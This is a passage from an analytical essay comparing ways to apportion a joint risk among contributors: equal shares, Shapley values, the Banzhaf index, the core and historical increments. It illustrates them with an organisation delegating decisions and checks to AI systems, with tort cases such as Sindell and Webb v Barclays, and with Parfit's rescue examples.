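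If all the contributors are identical, any rule that divides the whole risk and treats identical contributors alike must give them equal shares. The three identical AI developers in the earlier example, with 89.28 points of risk between them, would get 29.76 points each.

An old rule of American maritime law divided property damage from a collision or stranding equally among the parties at fault, however unequal their fault. The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the rule in *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc* (1975). The *Mary A. Whalen* had run aground after its master was negligent and the Coast Guard failed to maintain a breakwater light. Lloyd's Law Reports (1975), in its entry on *The "Mary A. Whalen"*, gives the division of fault as 75 percent to the vessel and 25 percent to the Coast Guard. Under the old rule, the Coast Guard would have borne half the loss. The Court noted that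 lower courts were calling the rule "unfair" and "illogical", and that nearly every other major maritime nation divided damage by degree of fault. The Court adopted that approach but kept equal division for cases where the parties are equally to blame or nobody can fairly measure their fault.

Five years later, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered contributors who really were hard to tell apart. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a synthetic oestrogen sold to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug from an identical formula, and after so many years neither side could identify the maker of her mother's pills. In an earlier case, two hunters had fired negligently towards the same man, and the court had held each liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he had not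 caused it. The court declined to simply extend that rule to DES, where only five of the roughly 200 makers, or about 2.5 percent, were before it on appeal.

The court divided the damages by sales rather than equally among the companies. Sindell claimed that six or seven firms had made 90 percent of the DES on the market. If she sued the makers of a "substantial" share of it, each would pay the part of the damages that matched its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

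The majority reasoned that each maker would end up paying for roughly the harm its own product had caused. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay for an injury it very probably did not cause. Both points are correct, because a firm with a tenth of the market pays a tenth of every judgment, including the nine in ten that involve another firm's pills, but over many cases its overpayments and underpayments cancel out. Some courts apply similar reasoning more widely and award compensation in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. The comparative study *Proportional Liability* describes this practice.

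But the errors cancel only because each injury has one source. The total harm from DES is the sum of the harms from each company's DES, and each company's sales are a fair guide to its part. Market share could work the same way for an AI model that many firms run under identical conditions, if it caused separate accidents that nobody could trace to one firm. In the three-step organisation, 15 of the 18 points have no single source, so there is no true division for the shares to approach, even if a court saw many such organisations.

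### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued against using shares to decide how to act. The first of his "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" is the "share-of-the-total view", which holds that the good a person does by joining a group is that person's share of what the group achieves.

In the First Rescue Mission, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that saves them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other lives alone. In the Second Rescue Mission, a hundred lives again depend on four people, but only four are available, and one of them could instead save fifty other lives alone.

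| Mission | Share of the person who joins | Lives that person could save elsewhere | Total saved if the person joins | Total saved if the person goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 ÷ 5 = 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Second | 100 ÷ 4 = 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Someone who wants the largest share makes the wrong choice in both cases. In the first, they join a group that does not need a fifth member, and ten people die. In the second, they leave a group that cannot succeed with three, and fifty more people die than necessary.

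Parfit considers correcting a rescuer's share by adding the effect of joining on everyone else's shares. In the first mission, the fifth rescuer cuts the other four shares from 25 to 20, so the corrected figure is 20 − 4 × 5 = 0. In the second, joining raises three other shares from zero to 25, so the figure is 25 + 75 = 100. The corrected figures lead to the right choices, but they are no longer shares, because each of the four rescuers in the second mission now counts as saving all hundred people. Parfit accepts this because each of them does save a hundred, with the help of the others.

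The repair gives the marginal contribution under every rule that divides the full total. If shares always sum to the total, a person's own share plus the changes in everyone else's shares must equal the change in the total, which is the marginal contribution. For example, step C's equal share is 6, and adding C raises the shares of A and B from 4.5 to 6 each. The sum is 6 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 9, which is C's last-in contribution. A decision-maker could therefore use the marginal contribution directly instead of calculating a share and correcting it.

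A good reply in defense of equal shares is that Parfit was asking how to choose between acts, whereas shares divide credit or blame afterwards. In a Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on the platform when four would have been enough. None of them individually makes a difference, but together they save a hundred lives, and if there is a reward, it seems absurd to give them nothing. Equal shares credit each with twenty lives. In 1984 Parfit responded by looking at what sets of acts do together, but Parfit (1988), in the draft *What We Together Do*, withdrew that response and held that nobody ever needs to appeal to such joint effects.

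Marginal credits can also add up to more than the achievement. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post that takes Parfit's side, mentions a debater who wins by two judges' votes to one. The debater and the two judges in the majority were each necessary, so all three get full credit for one victory, but a single prize could not be paid in full to each of them.

The reply works only if people do not make their choices to gain credit. In the First Rescue Mission, a rescuer who expects a reward for each life credited to them in the final accounts would receive twenty rewards for joining and ten for leaving.

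### Charging a step that does no harm

Suppose the organisation takes a fourth step, D, and lets an AI system write the canteen menu. D adds nothing to the risk of any combination, so the total stays at 18. Equal division now assigns 4.5 points to each step, and the other three managers' shares fall by a quarter. Equal surplus assigns 5.75 to A, 4.75 to B, and 3.75 to both C and D. Step C, letting the reserve staff go, doubled the risk from 9 to 18, but it gets the same share as the menu because neither step is dangerous alone.

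This weakness tends to grow with the number of steps. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) calculates which blend of the Shapley share and equal division comes closest to equal surplus. Equal division makes up none of that blend with two contributors, a fifth with three, and slightly more than half with five.

Proportional rules give D nothing and leave the other shares unchanged. However, dividing the total in proportion to first-in risk also gives C nothing. For their averaged rule, Hiraki and colleagues instead propose splitting the remainder only among contributors whose first-in or last-in contribution is not zero. This excludes D from the split but includes C. But a step may get no share if it adds risk only when combined with some but not all of the other steps.

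Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, point out that "no contribution, no share" is a moral assumption. Applied to national income, it would justify giving nothing to the unemployed. They replace it with a weaker condition, that the share of a contributor who adds nothing may depend on the size of the total but not on how the others produce it. If the shares must also sum to the total, be equal for equal contributors, and add up when risks are added, the only rules left are combinations of the Shapley share and equal division. A blend with one-fifth equal division would assign D 0.9 points. Departments might agree to that as a form of mutual insurance. Without such an agreement, the argument about income applies poorly to risk, since need can be a reason to receive money but is hardly a reason to bear blame.

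Equal division also fails to give extra credit to steps that make things safer. Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players*, contrast the Shapley share, which gives zero to a contributor who changes nothing, with equal division, which gives zero to one whose presence reduces every total to zero. If a department installed a perfect shutdown mechanism that removed all 18 points, its share would be zero, the same as the shares of the departments that had created them.

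### Counting the steps differently

An equal share also depends on what counts as one step. If the organisation records the dismissals of its day staff and its night staff separately, there are four steps of 4.5 points each. The dismissals then account for 9 points instead of 6, although the risk has not changed. If it instead records A and B as a single automation programme, there are two steps of 9 points each, and the programme accounts for 9 points instead of 12. Anyone who expects to be assigned an equal share therefore has a reason to combine their own steps and list other people's separately.

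No formula removes this problem entirely. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and Splitting in Cooperative Games*, proved that a rule that divides the whole total and ignores the contributors' names cannot always be immune to both merging and splitting. In terms of risk, their proof uses a step X that carries 1 point alone and a bundle T that carries 3 alone, while the two together carry 6.

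- T might consist of three steps exactly like X. Four identical steps then divide 6 points, each gets 1.5, and T gets 4.5.
- T might instead consist of Y, which carries 1 point alone, and Z, which carries 2, where X and Y together carry 4. Seen as a bundle, X and Y have 4 points and Z has 2. Three independent steps of 2 points each would look the same if two of them formed a bundle, and each of those would get 2. So X and Y get 4 between them, or 2 each, and Z gets 2. T, which is Y and Z, gets 4.

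No rule can be unaffected by both merging and splitting steps, because it would have to give T both 4.5 and 4. The Shapley share is affected too, but equal division is especially sensitive because it uses only the total and the number of steps.

A partial answer is to divide the total in two stages, first among fixed groups and then within each group. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) does this with the equal-surplus rule. If A, B and C belong to three different departments, each department gets 6 points. The staffing department can then list one dismissal or twenty without changing the other departments' shares, but there can still be disputes over what counts as a department.

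Dividing in proportion to sales avoids this difficulty, because if a drug company splits in two, the halves together sell as much as the whole did. Some measures of delegation also add up this way, such as the number of decisions handed to an AI system, but they can be poor guides to danger. Step C, letting the reserve staff go, hands over no decisions, so it would carry none of the risk on that measure.

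## Shapley shares, or averaging over every order

Letting the reserve staff go (step C) adds nothing to the risk if it is the first step the organisation takes, and 9 points if it is the last. Its Shapley share lies between these figures and is the average of what it adds across every possible order of the steps. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this rule in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn something together and must divide it. Here the steps replace the players, and the joint risk replaces the earnings.

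Three steps allow six orders.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| B, C, A | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 51 | 36 | 21 |
| Shapley share (sum ÷ 6) | 8.5 | 6 | 3.5 |

Each order ends with all three steps in place, so each row sums to 18, and so do the averages. The orders are hypothetical, so the shares are the same whichever step actually came first, unless someone averages only over realistic orders, which produces a different kind of share.

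For n steps forming the full set N, the Shapley share of step i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of steps in S. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1. The steps in S can precede i in |S|! different orders, the remaining steps can follow it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders in all. The fraction is therefore the chance that exactly the steps in S come before i in a random order. With three steps, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each single step, and 1/3 for the other two together. For A this gives

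2/3 + 8/6 + 5/6 + 17/3 = 8.5.

### An equal split of every interaction

A shorter calculation divides each source of risk separately. The 6 points that need both A and B appear when the organisation takes the later of the two steps. A and B each come later in half of the orders, so each gets 3 points. The 6 points that need all three steps appear with the last step. Each step is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 2 points.

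| Source of the risk | Points | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A with B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A with C | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A with B and C | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 8.5 | 6 | 3.5 |

A step's Shapley share is the risk it produces alone plus an equal part of each interaction it is involved in. The same rule applies when an interaction is negative. The two overlapping grants of authority over payments, P and Q, each produce 10 points of risk alone and have an interaction of −10, so each has a share of 10 − 5 = 5 points.

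With only two contributors, the Shapley rule gives the same result as equal surplus. It assigns 263 of the 590 extra deaths in the insulation workers' study to asbestos and 327 to smoking. Klebe and colleagues' objection to dividing the deaths that needed both causes still applies, because the Shapley rule splits those deaths in half by convention, and that convention needs to be justified.

### Why four conditions leave only one rule

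The usual case for the convention is that it follows from four conditions, or axioms.

- Full division: the shares sum to the total risk.
- Symmetry: two steps that add the same amount to every set of other steps get the same share.
- Zero for a step that never matters: a step that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a joint risk is the sum of two separate risks, each step's share of it is the sum of its shares of the two.

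The Shapley share is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Suppose the only risk were the 6 points that need both A and B. Step C would never matter, so it would get zero. A and B would be interchangeable, so they would get equal shares. The shares must sum to 6, so each would get 3 points. The same argument determines how to divide every other row in the table of sources, and additivity then requires adding up the shares in each column. Any joint risk function can be broken down into such rows, so the four conditions always determine the shares.

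Each condition rules out some other rules. Without additivity, a rule could divide the total equally among all the steps that ever matter, giving A, B and C 6 points each and the canteen menu (step D) nothing. Without symmetry, it could assign each step what it adds in one fixed order, such as 2, 7 and 9 points. Without the condition about steps that never matter, it could blend the Shapley share with equal division among all the steps, which would give the menu some of the total.

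*Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) shows that the conditions determine the shares even if they are required to hold only for the risk in question, for the smaller problems left when some steps are unavailable, and for the sums and differences of these. This largely answers an objection an organisation might raise, that it has one particular risk to divide and no interest in how a rule treats imaginary ones.

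### Young's alternative to additivity

Additivity is the least intuitive of the four conditions, and the economist Peyton Young found a way to do without it. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), a working paper that preceded a 1985 journal article, he kept full division and symmetry and replaced the other two conditions with strong monotonicity. Under this condition, if a step's marginal contribution to every set of other steps is at least as large in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large too. A step whose marginal contributions stay the same must therefore keep the same share, whatever else changes.

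To apply the proof to C, first remove every source of risk that does not involve C. This cannot change C's share, because C's marginal contributions depend only on the interactions that include it. That leaves 3 points from A with C and 6 points from all three steps, 9 in total. B appears only in the 6 points, so removing the other 3 cannot change B's share. The three steps are then interchangeable and get 2 points each. B's share of the 9 points is therefore also 2, which leaves 7 for A and C. These two are interchangeable in the 9-point problem, so each gets 3.5. C's share of the original 18 points must also be 3.5. The proof never adds shares from separate risks together.

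Young's condition is useful in practice because it keeps a step's share from rising when only another step's own risk has risen. Suppose the AI system that makes the operating decisions turns out to be more dangerous, so that the risk from A alone rises from 2 to 5 points while the interactions stay the same. The total rises to 21, and C's equal share rises from 6 to 7, although letting the staff go is no more dangerous than before. C's Shapley share stays at 3.5.

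But the protection is limited, because a step's marginal contributions also depend on other people's decisions. If the organisation replaced the AI system with one that was harder to take work back from, the interaction of A with C might rise from 3 points to 9. C's share would then rise from 3.5 to 6.5, even though the staffing department had done nothing new.

### Whether the conditions suit a risk from delegation

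Full division makes sense when there is a bill to pay. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) read it as the legal principle that the victim is compensated for the whole damage and no more. When a risk has not yet led to harm, there is no compensation to divide. An auditor who reports last-in contributions of 17, 13 and 9 gives the board correct information, and forcing the figures to sum to 18 would only make the report less informative. The condition therefore suits compensation and insurance premiums better than warnings.

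Symmetry depends only on effects on risk. Suppose the managers responsible for A and C contribute equally to some danger, but one of them had read a report warning of it. Most people would want to blame that manager more. A weighted Shapley share can reflect this, since it still divides the risk by interactions but splits each interaction unequally. The weights must come from a judgement about fault, because the joint risk function contains no information about who knew what.

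Giving a zero share to a step that never adds harm also fits blame for harm better than blame for conduct. Ferey and Dehez imagine three people who push a parked car off a mountain while a fourth, Smith, drives too fast on a distant highway. Smith has behaved badly, but his driving adds no harm to any combination of the others' acts, so he pays nothing for the car. Similarly, a department that recklessly gave an AI system a power the system could never use would have no Shapley share. Anyone who still wanted to discipline the department would need a different measure.

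The best defence of additivity concerns harms that can be settled separately. Ferey and Dehez describe three polluters on a lake with two fish farms. Either the first or the second polluter would have destroyed one farm on its own, and either the second or the third would have destroyed the other. The second polluter owes half the damage at each farm. Under an additive rule, it pays the same whether a court hears one case or two, so nobody gains by merging or separating the lawsuits.

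For delegation, this argument depends on what v measures. A firm could divide expected losses site by site, because the expected losses at two sites add up. But if v is the chance that at least one site is lost, two independent chances of 10 percent combine to 19 percent, while shares calculated for each site would sum to 20 percent. The firm then has to analyse both sites together, so additivity loses the practical advantage that made it attractive in court.

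Some game theorists have never liked the additivity condition. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a standard textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and the zero condition. Young's theorem weakens this criticism, because anyone who rejects additivity but accepts strong monotonicity gets the same shares.

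### The Banzhaf index and the core

The Banzhaf index, which began as a measure of voting power, also averages marginal contributions, but it gives every set of other steps the same weight. It is a step's expected contribution if the organisation tossed a separate coin for each other step to decide whether to take it. For A, this is (2 + 8 + 5 + 17) ÷ 4 = 8.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
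| Shapley share | 8.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 18 |
| Banzhaf index | 8 | 5.5 | 3 | 16.5 |

The missing 1.5 points come from the three-way interaction. A step receives credit for it only when both of the other steps are present, which happens in one of the four coin-toss combinations. Each step therefore gets a quarter of the 6 points, and the last quarter is left unassigned. The index would be a sensible forecast of what a step adds if the other decisions were open and equally likely to go either way. It can't divide the full 18 points without rescaling, and multiplying the figures by 18 ÷ 16.5 gives about 8.7, 6 and 3.3.

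The core, by contrast, sets limits on the shares but doesn't choose among the divisions that meet them. When several towns share the cost of a water system, a natural limit is that no town or group of towns should pay more than it would cost them to build their own. A division that breaks this limit gives somebody a reason to leave. For the three delegation steps, the limit would allow at most 2 points for A, 1 for B and none for C. These sum to 3, so no division of the 18 points can satisfy it, and the core is empty.

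The opposite limit works better here. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) require each group of wrongdoers to pay at least the damage it would have caused alone. Because the total is fixed, no group then pays more than the damage it added to what the others would have caused. They call a division that meets this requirement unobjectionable. The table shows that the Shapley shares meet it.

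| Group | Risk it would cause alone | Combined Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8.5 |
| B | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3.5 |
| A and B | 9 | 14.5 |
| A and C | 5 | 12 |
| B and C | 1 | 9.5 |

Passing is a weak distinction, though, because equal shares of 6 also pass, as does dividing in proportion to first-in risk, which assigns 12 points to A and none to C. The limit excludes only extreme results, such as assigning C more than the 9 points it adds to the risk of the other two.

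When steps duplicate each other, the other of the two limits is the one that can be met. P and Q would each cause 10 points alone, but there are only 10 points to divide, so they cannot both be assigned at least 10. Any split of the 10 points satisfies the limit used for water systems. A delegation programme with both kinds of interaction may satisfy neither limit, but the Shapley share always exists.

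### Credit for joint projects

Some of the keenest advocates of Shapley shares are effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many effective altruists measure a donation by the difference it makes, which is its last-in contribution. Sempere, in *Shapley values*, argues that this measure goes wrong when several people contribute.

In one of the examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they choose the joint project, each can claim to have made a difference of 15, because it would have failed if either had not contributed. Two donors who each wanted to claim the largest difference would choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley shares are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the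 separate ones, so donors who wanted the largest Shapley share would choose the separate projects.

The opposite problem arises with Newton and Leibniz. They invented calculus independently, so neither made a difference, yet it seems wrong to give neither any credit. The Shapley share gives each of them half. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm by imagining ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The first release does all the damage, which Sempere sets at 10 million units, and if any one person had refused, the other nine would still have caused it. Each person's Shapley share is 1 million units.

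Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* is more concerned with how cooperation suffers when each organisation counts only the difference it makes. A donor who says that $5,000 for bed nets saved a life leaves out the officials who collected the malaria data, the local partners who distributed the nets, and whoever paid for the distribution. If every organisation counts this way, each also has a reason to get others to spend first. Manheim thinks this makes the movement a worse partner for governments and other charities that share its aims.

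Manheim's numerical example has three teams trying to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success. If the other two are going ahead anyway, each team has a 12.5 percent chance of being the only one to succeed. Those chances sum to 37.5 percent across the three teams, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 percent. The Shapley share credits each team with a third of the 87.5 percent, or about 29 percent. A commenter replied that 12.5 percent is the right figure for a team that knows the others are committed, and Manheim answered that large funders rarely know this. Their dispute is about whether shares can guide choices. A share of 29 percent each is easier to defend as a way of giving credit afterwards, because the teams are identical.

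### Joint liability

Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's act. Ferey and Dehez point out that this test measures only the last-in contribution, and they propose using the Shapley share to measure a defendant's contribution even when the last-in contribution is zero.

They illustrate this with a salmon pond in which the fish die if the water contains more than 75 units of a chemical. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each. The large firm's pollution was necessary, because the other two would have reached only 60 units. Neither smaller firm's pollution was necessary, because the large firm and the other small one would still have reached 80. Under the usual test, the large firm would be liable, although it could not have killed the fish alone, and the other two would go free.

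In a random order, the large firm pushes the pond over the threshold unless it comes first, so its Shapley share is two thirds. Each small firm does so only when it comes second, right after the large firm. This happens in one of the six orders, so each small firm pays a sixth of the damage. Dividing by the amounts poured in would charge the large firm only about 45 percent, because that method doesn't account for the fact that the damage could not have happened without the large firm.

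*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* also prefers the Shapley share to a legal alternative, the NESS test, which an act passes if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. All three polluters pass, but the test does not determine how much each should pay.

Ferey and Dehez also argue that judges already reason this way. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an employee whose leg had been weakened by polio fell on her employer's badly kept forecourt. The hospital that treated her then negligently advised an amputation she did not need. The English Court of Appeal put the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the further damage from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first amount and a quarter of the second, because without the fall she would not have been in the hospital's care.

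| | Bank pays | Hospital trust pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley share | £109,949 | £56,004 |
| The court's division | £81,947 | £84,006 |

Ferey and Dehez describe the court's division as a weighted Shapley share, with weights of 25 and 75 percent. The description is accurate, but it proves little about how the judges thought, because when each wrongdoer aggravates the damage done by earlier ones, every unobjectionable division is a weighted Shapley share for some choice of weights. Any decision that made the bank pay for at least the fall, and the trust for no more than the amputation, would have fitted equally well. The comparison is useful because it separates two questions. The court worked out which damage each party would have caused without the other, and only then considered who was more at fault for the damage that needed both.

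A company dividing liability for an AI failure could proceed in the same order. It could first accept that 6 points of risk arose only because A and B were combined, and then argue about whether the department that handed over the checks should bear more than half of those 6 points.

### Portfolio risk

Banks also divide joint risks among contributors that usually offset each other. *Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) uses Shapley shares to attribute the risk of a financial model or portfolio to its components. Suppose holdings A and B have unrelated returns, with standard deviations (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 3 and 4. Because gains on one often coincide with losses on the other, the portfolio's standard deviation is √(9 + 16) = 5 rather than 7. A adds 3 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its Shapley share is 2. B's share is 3.

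Each holding's share is smaller than its stand-alone risk, so both holdings get some of the benefit of diversification. Chen proves that this is always so for a portfolio if, under the chosen risk measure, the combined risk of two portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. When AI delegation steps worsen each other, their shares are instead larger than their stand-alone risks.

Euler's decomposition, common in finance, is another reasonable way to divide the same portfolio's risk. It measures how fast the total risk grows as each holding grows slightly, and gives shares of 9/5 = 1.8 and 16/5 = 3.2. These also sum to 5, and the method treats identical holdings alike and assigns no risk to a holding that carries none. Chen accepts this as a fair allocation too. The decomposition fails the additivity condition, but Chen defends that condition mainly because it keeps the calculation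 transparent in complicated models, which is a weaker claim than saying that fairness requires it.

Euler's method works only if doubling every holding doubles the risk. A decision to hand over the checks, or to let the reserve staff go, has no natural size to double, so the method has no direct equivalent for the three steps. If delegation can vary by degree, such as in the share of cases an AI system decides, a method that assigns risk based on the effect of small increases might be worth trying.

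### What counts as one step

Anyone who uses Shapley shares must first decide what the steps are, because the four conditions don't determine this. Sempere noticed the problem in a vaccination example. A state government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government and the charity count as two contributors, they split the extra 500,000 equally, and the charity is credited with 250,000 people. If the government instead counts as ten agencies that were all necessary, the extra 500,000 are divided eleven ways and the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, even though everyone's actions are the same.

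Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for machine learning, where researchers use Shapley shares to estimate how much each input influenced a model's output. They take a model with two inputs and add a third that is an exact copy of one of them. The copy contains no new information, so the model's outputs stay the same, but the shares can change. The uncopied input comes first in half of the orders with two inputs, but in only a third with three. Its share therefore depends less on what it adds alone and more on what it adds to the copied input, so the share changes whenever those two amounts differ.

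Steps A and B alone, which carry 9 points together, can show the effect. A's share is 5 and B's is 4. Suppose the organisation hands the checks to two AI systems, and either handover alone has the full effect of B. A's share becomes 2/3 + 16/3 = 6, and the two handovers get 1.5 each, or 3 together. Kumar and colleagues worry about this effect in audits for discrimination. If a model uses a sensitive characteristic and another input that always matches it, two auditors could get different figures for the same model, depending on whether they count one input or both.

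Two steps that are both necessary have the opposite effect. Suppose the organisation records A as two steps, connecting the AI system to the operating controls and authorising it to use them. Neither has any effect without the other, and the total is still 18. The two halves of A now get 1 point each from the 2 points for A alone. The 6 points from A with B are split three ways, so B gets 2 instead of 3. The 3 points from A with C are also split three ways, and the last 6 points are split four ways.

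| How the organisation records A | A's combined share | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 8.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Two steps, both necessary | 11 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Two steps, either one enough | 6 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The last row assumes that the organisation gives the operating decisions to two AI systems, either of which would create the whole danger. Finer divisions widen the range further. If A consisted of ten necessary parts, its combined share would be about 15.2 points, and with more parts it would approach 17, its last-in contribution. If A instead consisted of more and more interchangeable parts, its combined share would fall towards 2, its first-in contribution. The way somebody describes A can therefore move its Shapley share almost to either extreme, although the share was supposed to settle on a figure between them.

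As with equal shares, managers therefore have a reason to combine their own necessary steps and list other people's separately. The first split alone reduces B's share by a quarter.

One of several replies from defenders is that some splits reflect a real difference. If two people had to approve A separately and either could have refused, there were two more or less independent opportunities to prevent the harm, and it may be right for B's manager to answer for less. This defence works when each step is a decision that somebody could have made differently, but it doesn't justify splits that exist only on paper or that come from a single manager signing two forms.

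Another reply is to divide the risk in two stages, as with equal shares. If the two halves of A form one group, the group gets 8.5 points, B 6 and C 3.5, as before, and a second calculation divides the group's points between the halves. Manheim, who calls the Shapley share "indisputably correct" for cooperative situations, concedes in a footnote that this holds only after a decision about whether to credit groups or individuals. In a lawsuit the defendants are usually distinct people or companies, so the groups are mostly given. Inside an organisation, or between an AI developer and the firms that build on its model, someone has to choose the groups, and that choice can affect the shares more than the formula does.

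Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to use causal knowledge so that an input that merely follows from another gets no share. This requires dropping some of the orders and giving up symmetry, and they consider its dependence on prior knowledge a serious limitation.

Switching to the Banzhaf index solves only part of the problem. When A becomes two necessary steps, each gets an index of 4, so their total stays at 8. But B's index falls from 5.5 to 3.25 and C's from 3 to 1.5, which lowers the sum of all the indices from 16.5 to 12.75. A's manager can no longer gain or lose by splitting A, but the split leaves more of the 18 points unassigned. Knudsen and Østerdal's theorem, described earlier, implies that a rule cannot avoid every problem of this kind if it divides the full total and does not depend on who the contributors are.

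### The number of combinations

The Shapley formula requires the risk of every combination of steps. Twenty steps have more than a million combinations, too many for anyone to assess one by one.

An analyst can reduce the work by sampling many orders at random, adding the steps one at a time in each order and recording how much risk each step adds. Each step's average contribution approaches its Shapley share as more orders are sampled. The sampled shares always sum to the total, because the contributions in each order do. A hundred random orders of twenty steps need at most 2,000 risk estimates. In the three-step example, step A's contribution varies so much between orders that the average of a hundred draws would typically miss its true share of 8.5 by about 0.6 points. Cutting that error to a tenth would take a hundred times as many draws.

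Assuming that only pairs of steps interact may also be reasonable. The calculation for twenty steps then requires 20 single risks and 190 pair interactions, and each step's share is its own risk plus half of every interaction it takes part in. In the three-step example, this assumption would miss the 6 points of risk that arise only from all three steps together, which are a third of the total.

Both methods reduce the calculation, but neither provides the risk estimates. A machine learning researcher can run a model again with some inputs replaced, thousands of times if necessary. An organisation usually can't run a similar experiment to find out what would happen if it let the reserve staff go while people still made the decisions. It has to guess at that risk, and averaging over many orders doesn't remove the guesswork.

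## Shares that follow the order in which steps were taken

The Shapley share averages over six possible orders, but an organisation takes its steps in only one. A step's historical increment is the risk it added when the organisation took it. If the organisation handed over the operating decisions (A), then the checks (B), and then let the reserve staff go (C), the increments are 2, 7 and 9. They sum to 18 without any further rule, because each is measured from the risk level the previous step left.

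| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical increment | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Shapley share | 8.5 | 6 | 3.5 |

C has the largest historical increment but the smallest Shapley share. Its Shapley share is low because C comes before A in three of the six orders and adds nothing in them. People who favour the historical figures reply that none of those three orders happened. They argue that an AI system was already making the decisions when the staffing department acted, so a calculation that partly assumes otherwise misdescribes what the department did.

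Historical increments are also easy to calculate, because they need only three risk estimates, all for situations the organisation was really in. Shapley shares also need estimates for combinations that never existed. How finely somebody records the steps doesn't matter either. If the organisation again records A as two steps, connection and authorisation, these add 0 and 2 points, and B and C keep their 7 and 9. Knudsen and Østerdal's theorem about merging and splitting doesn't rule this out, because it covers rules that ignore who the contributors are, and historical increments depend on who acted when.

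The dates can be ambiguous, though. Suppose the board approved the AI checks in March, the dismissals took effect in May, and the checking system started work in July. The order is A, B, C by date of approval, but A, C, B by date of operation. The second order changes the increments to 2 for A, 3 for C and 13 for B, so the staffing department's figure falls from 9 to 3 although the risk is the same. If the board approved all three steps at one meeting and they took effect together, the dates give no order.

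### Whether coming last should count against a step

The case for charging C with 9 points is that whoever acts last knows the most. The staffing department could see that AI systems were both making and checking the decisions, and it could have prevented those 9 points of risk by keeping the staff. When A's manager acted first, the increase in risk that anyone could observe was only 2 points.

However, the earlier steps created the situation in which an ordinary saving became dangerous. A's manager may also have foreseen this, since A's expected effect was 11.6 points when the calculation included the steps A was likely to lead to. And if the last department's share includes every interaction that has built up, each department has a reason to hurry and go first.

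In *Webb v Barclays Bank*, historical increments would have charged the bank for the fall alone and the hospital trust for all the further damage from the amputation, whereas the court moved a quarter of that damage to the bank. Ferey and Dehez model cases like this as sequential liability games, which Napel and Welter (2017), in *Responsibility Based Allocation of cartel damages*, describe as models of the incremental harm from negligent acts in chronological order. In these games each increment depends on all the acts up to that point, and the Shapley share splits it equally among them. Applied to the increments of 2, 7 and 9, this gives

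A: 2 + 7/2 + 9/3 = 8.5  
B: 7/2 + 9/3 = 6.5  
C: 9/3 = 3.

The results are close to the ordinary Shapley shares of 8.5, 6 and 3.5, but calculating them requires only the three historical estimates. They differ a little because in the model no increment can occur without every earlier step, whereas B actually carries 1 point alone and C adds 3 points to A even without B. C's share can therefore be 9 or 3 for the same history, depending on whether the last department bears its whole increment or shares it with the departments that acted before.

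When steps duplicate each other, going last is an advantage. Of the two overlapping grants of authority over payments, the earlier one gets all 10 points and the later one gets none. With the five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the harm, the historical rule assigns the whole harm to the second mine and none to the other four, although all five were equally negligent.

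The argument that the last actor knew the most is about fault, and the order of steps is a poor measure of fault. C's increment would still be 9 if the board had ordered the dismissals and told the staffing manager nothing about the AI systems. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, apportion damage separately by causation and by degree of misconduct. The weights in a weighted Shapley share can reflect misconduct whether a department acted first or last.

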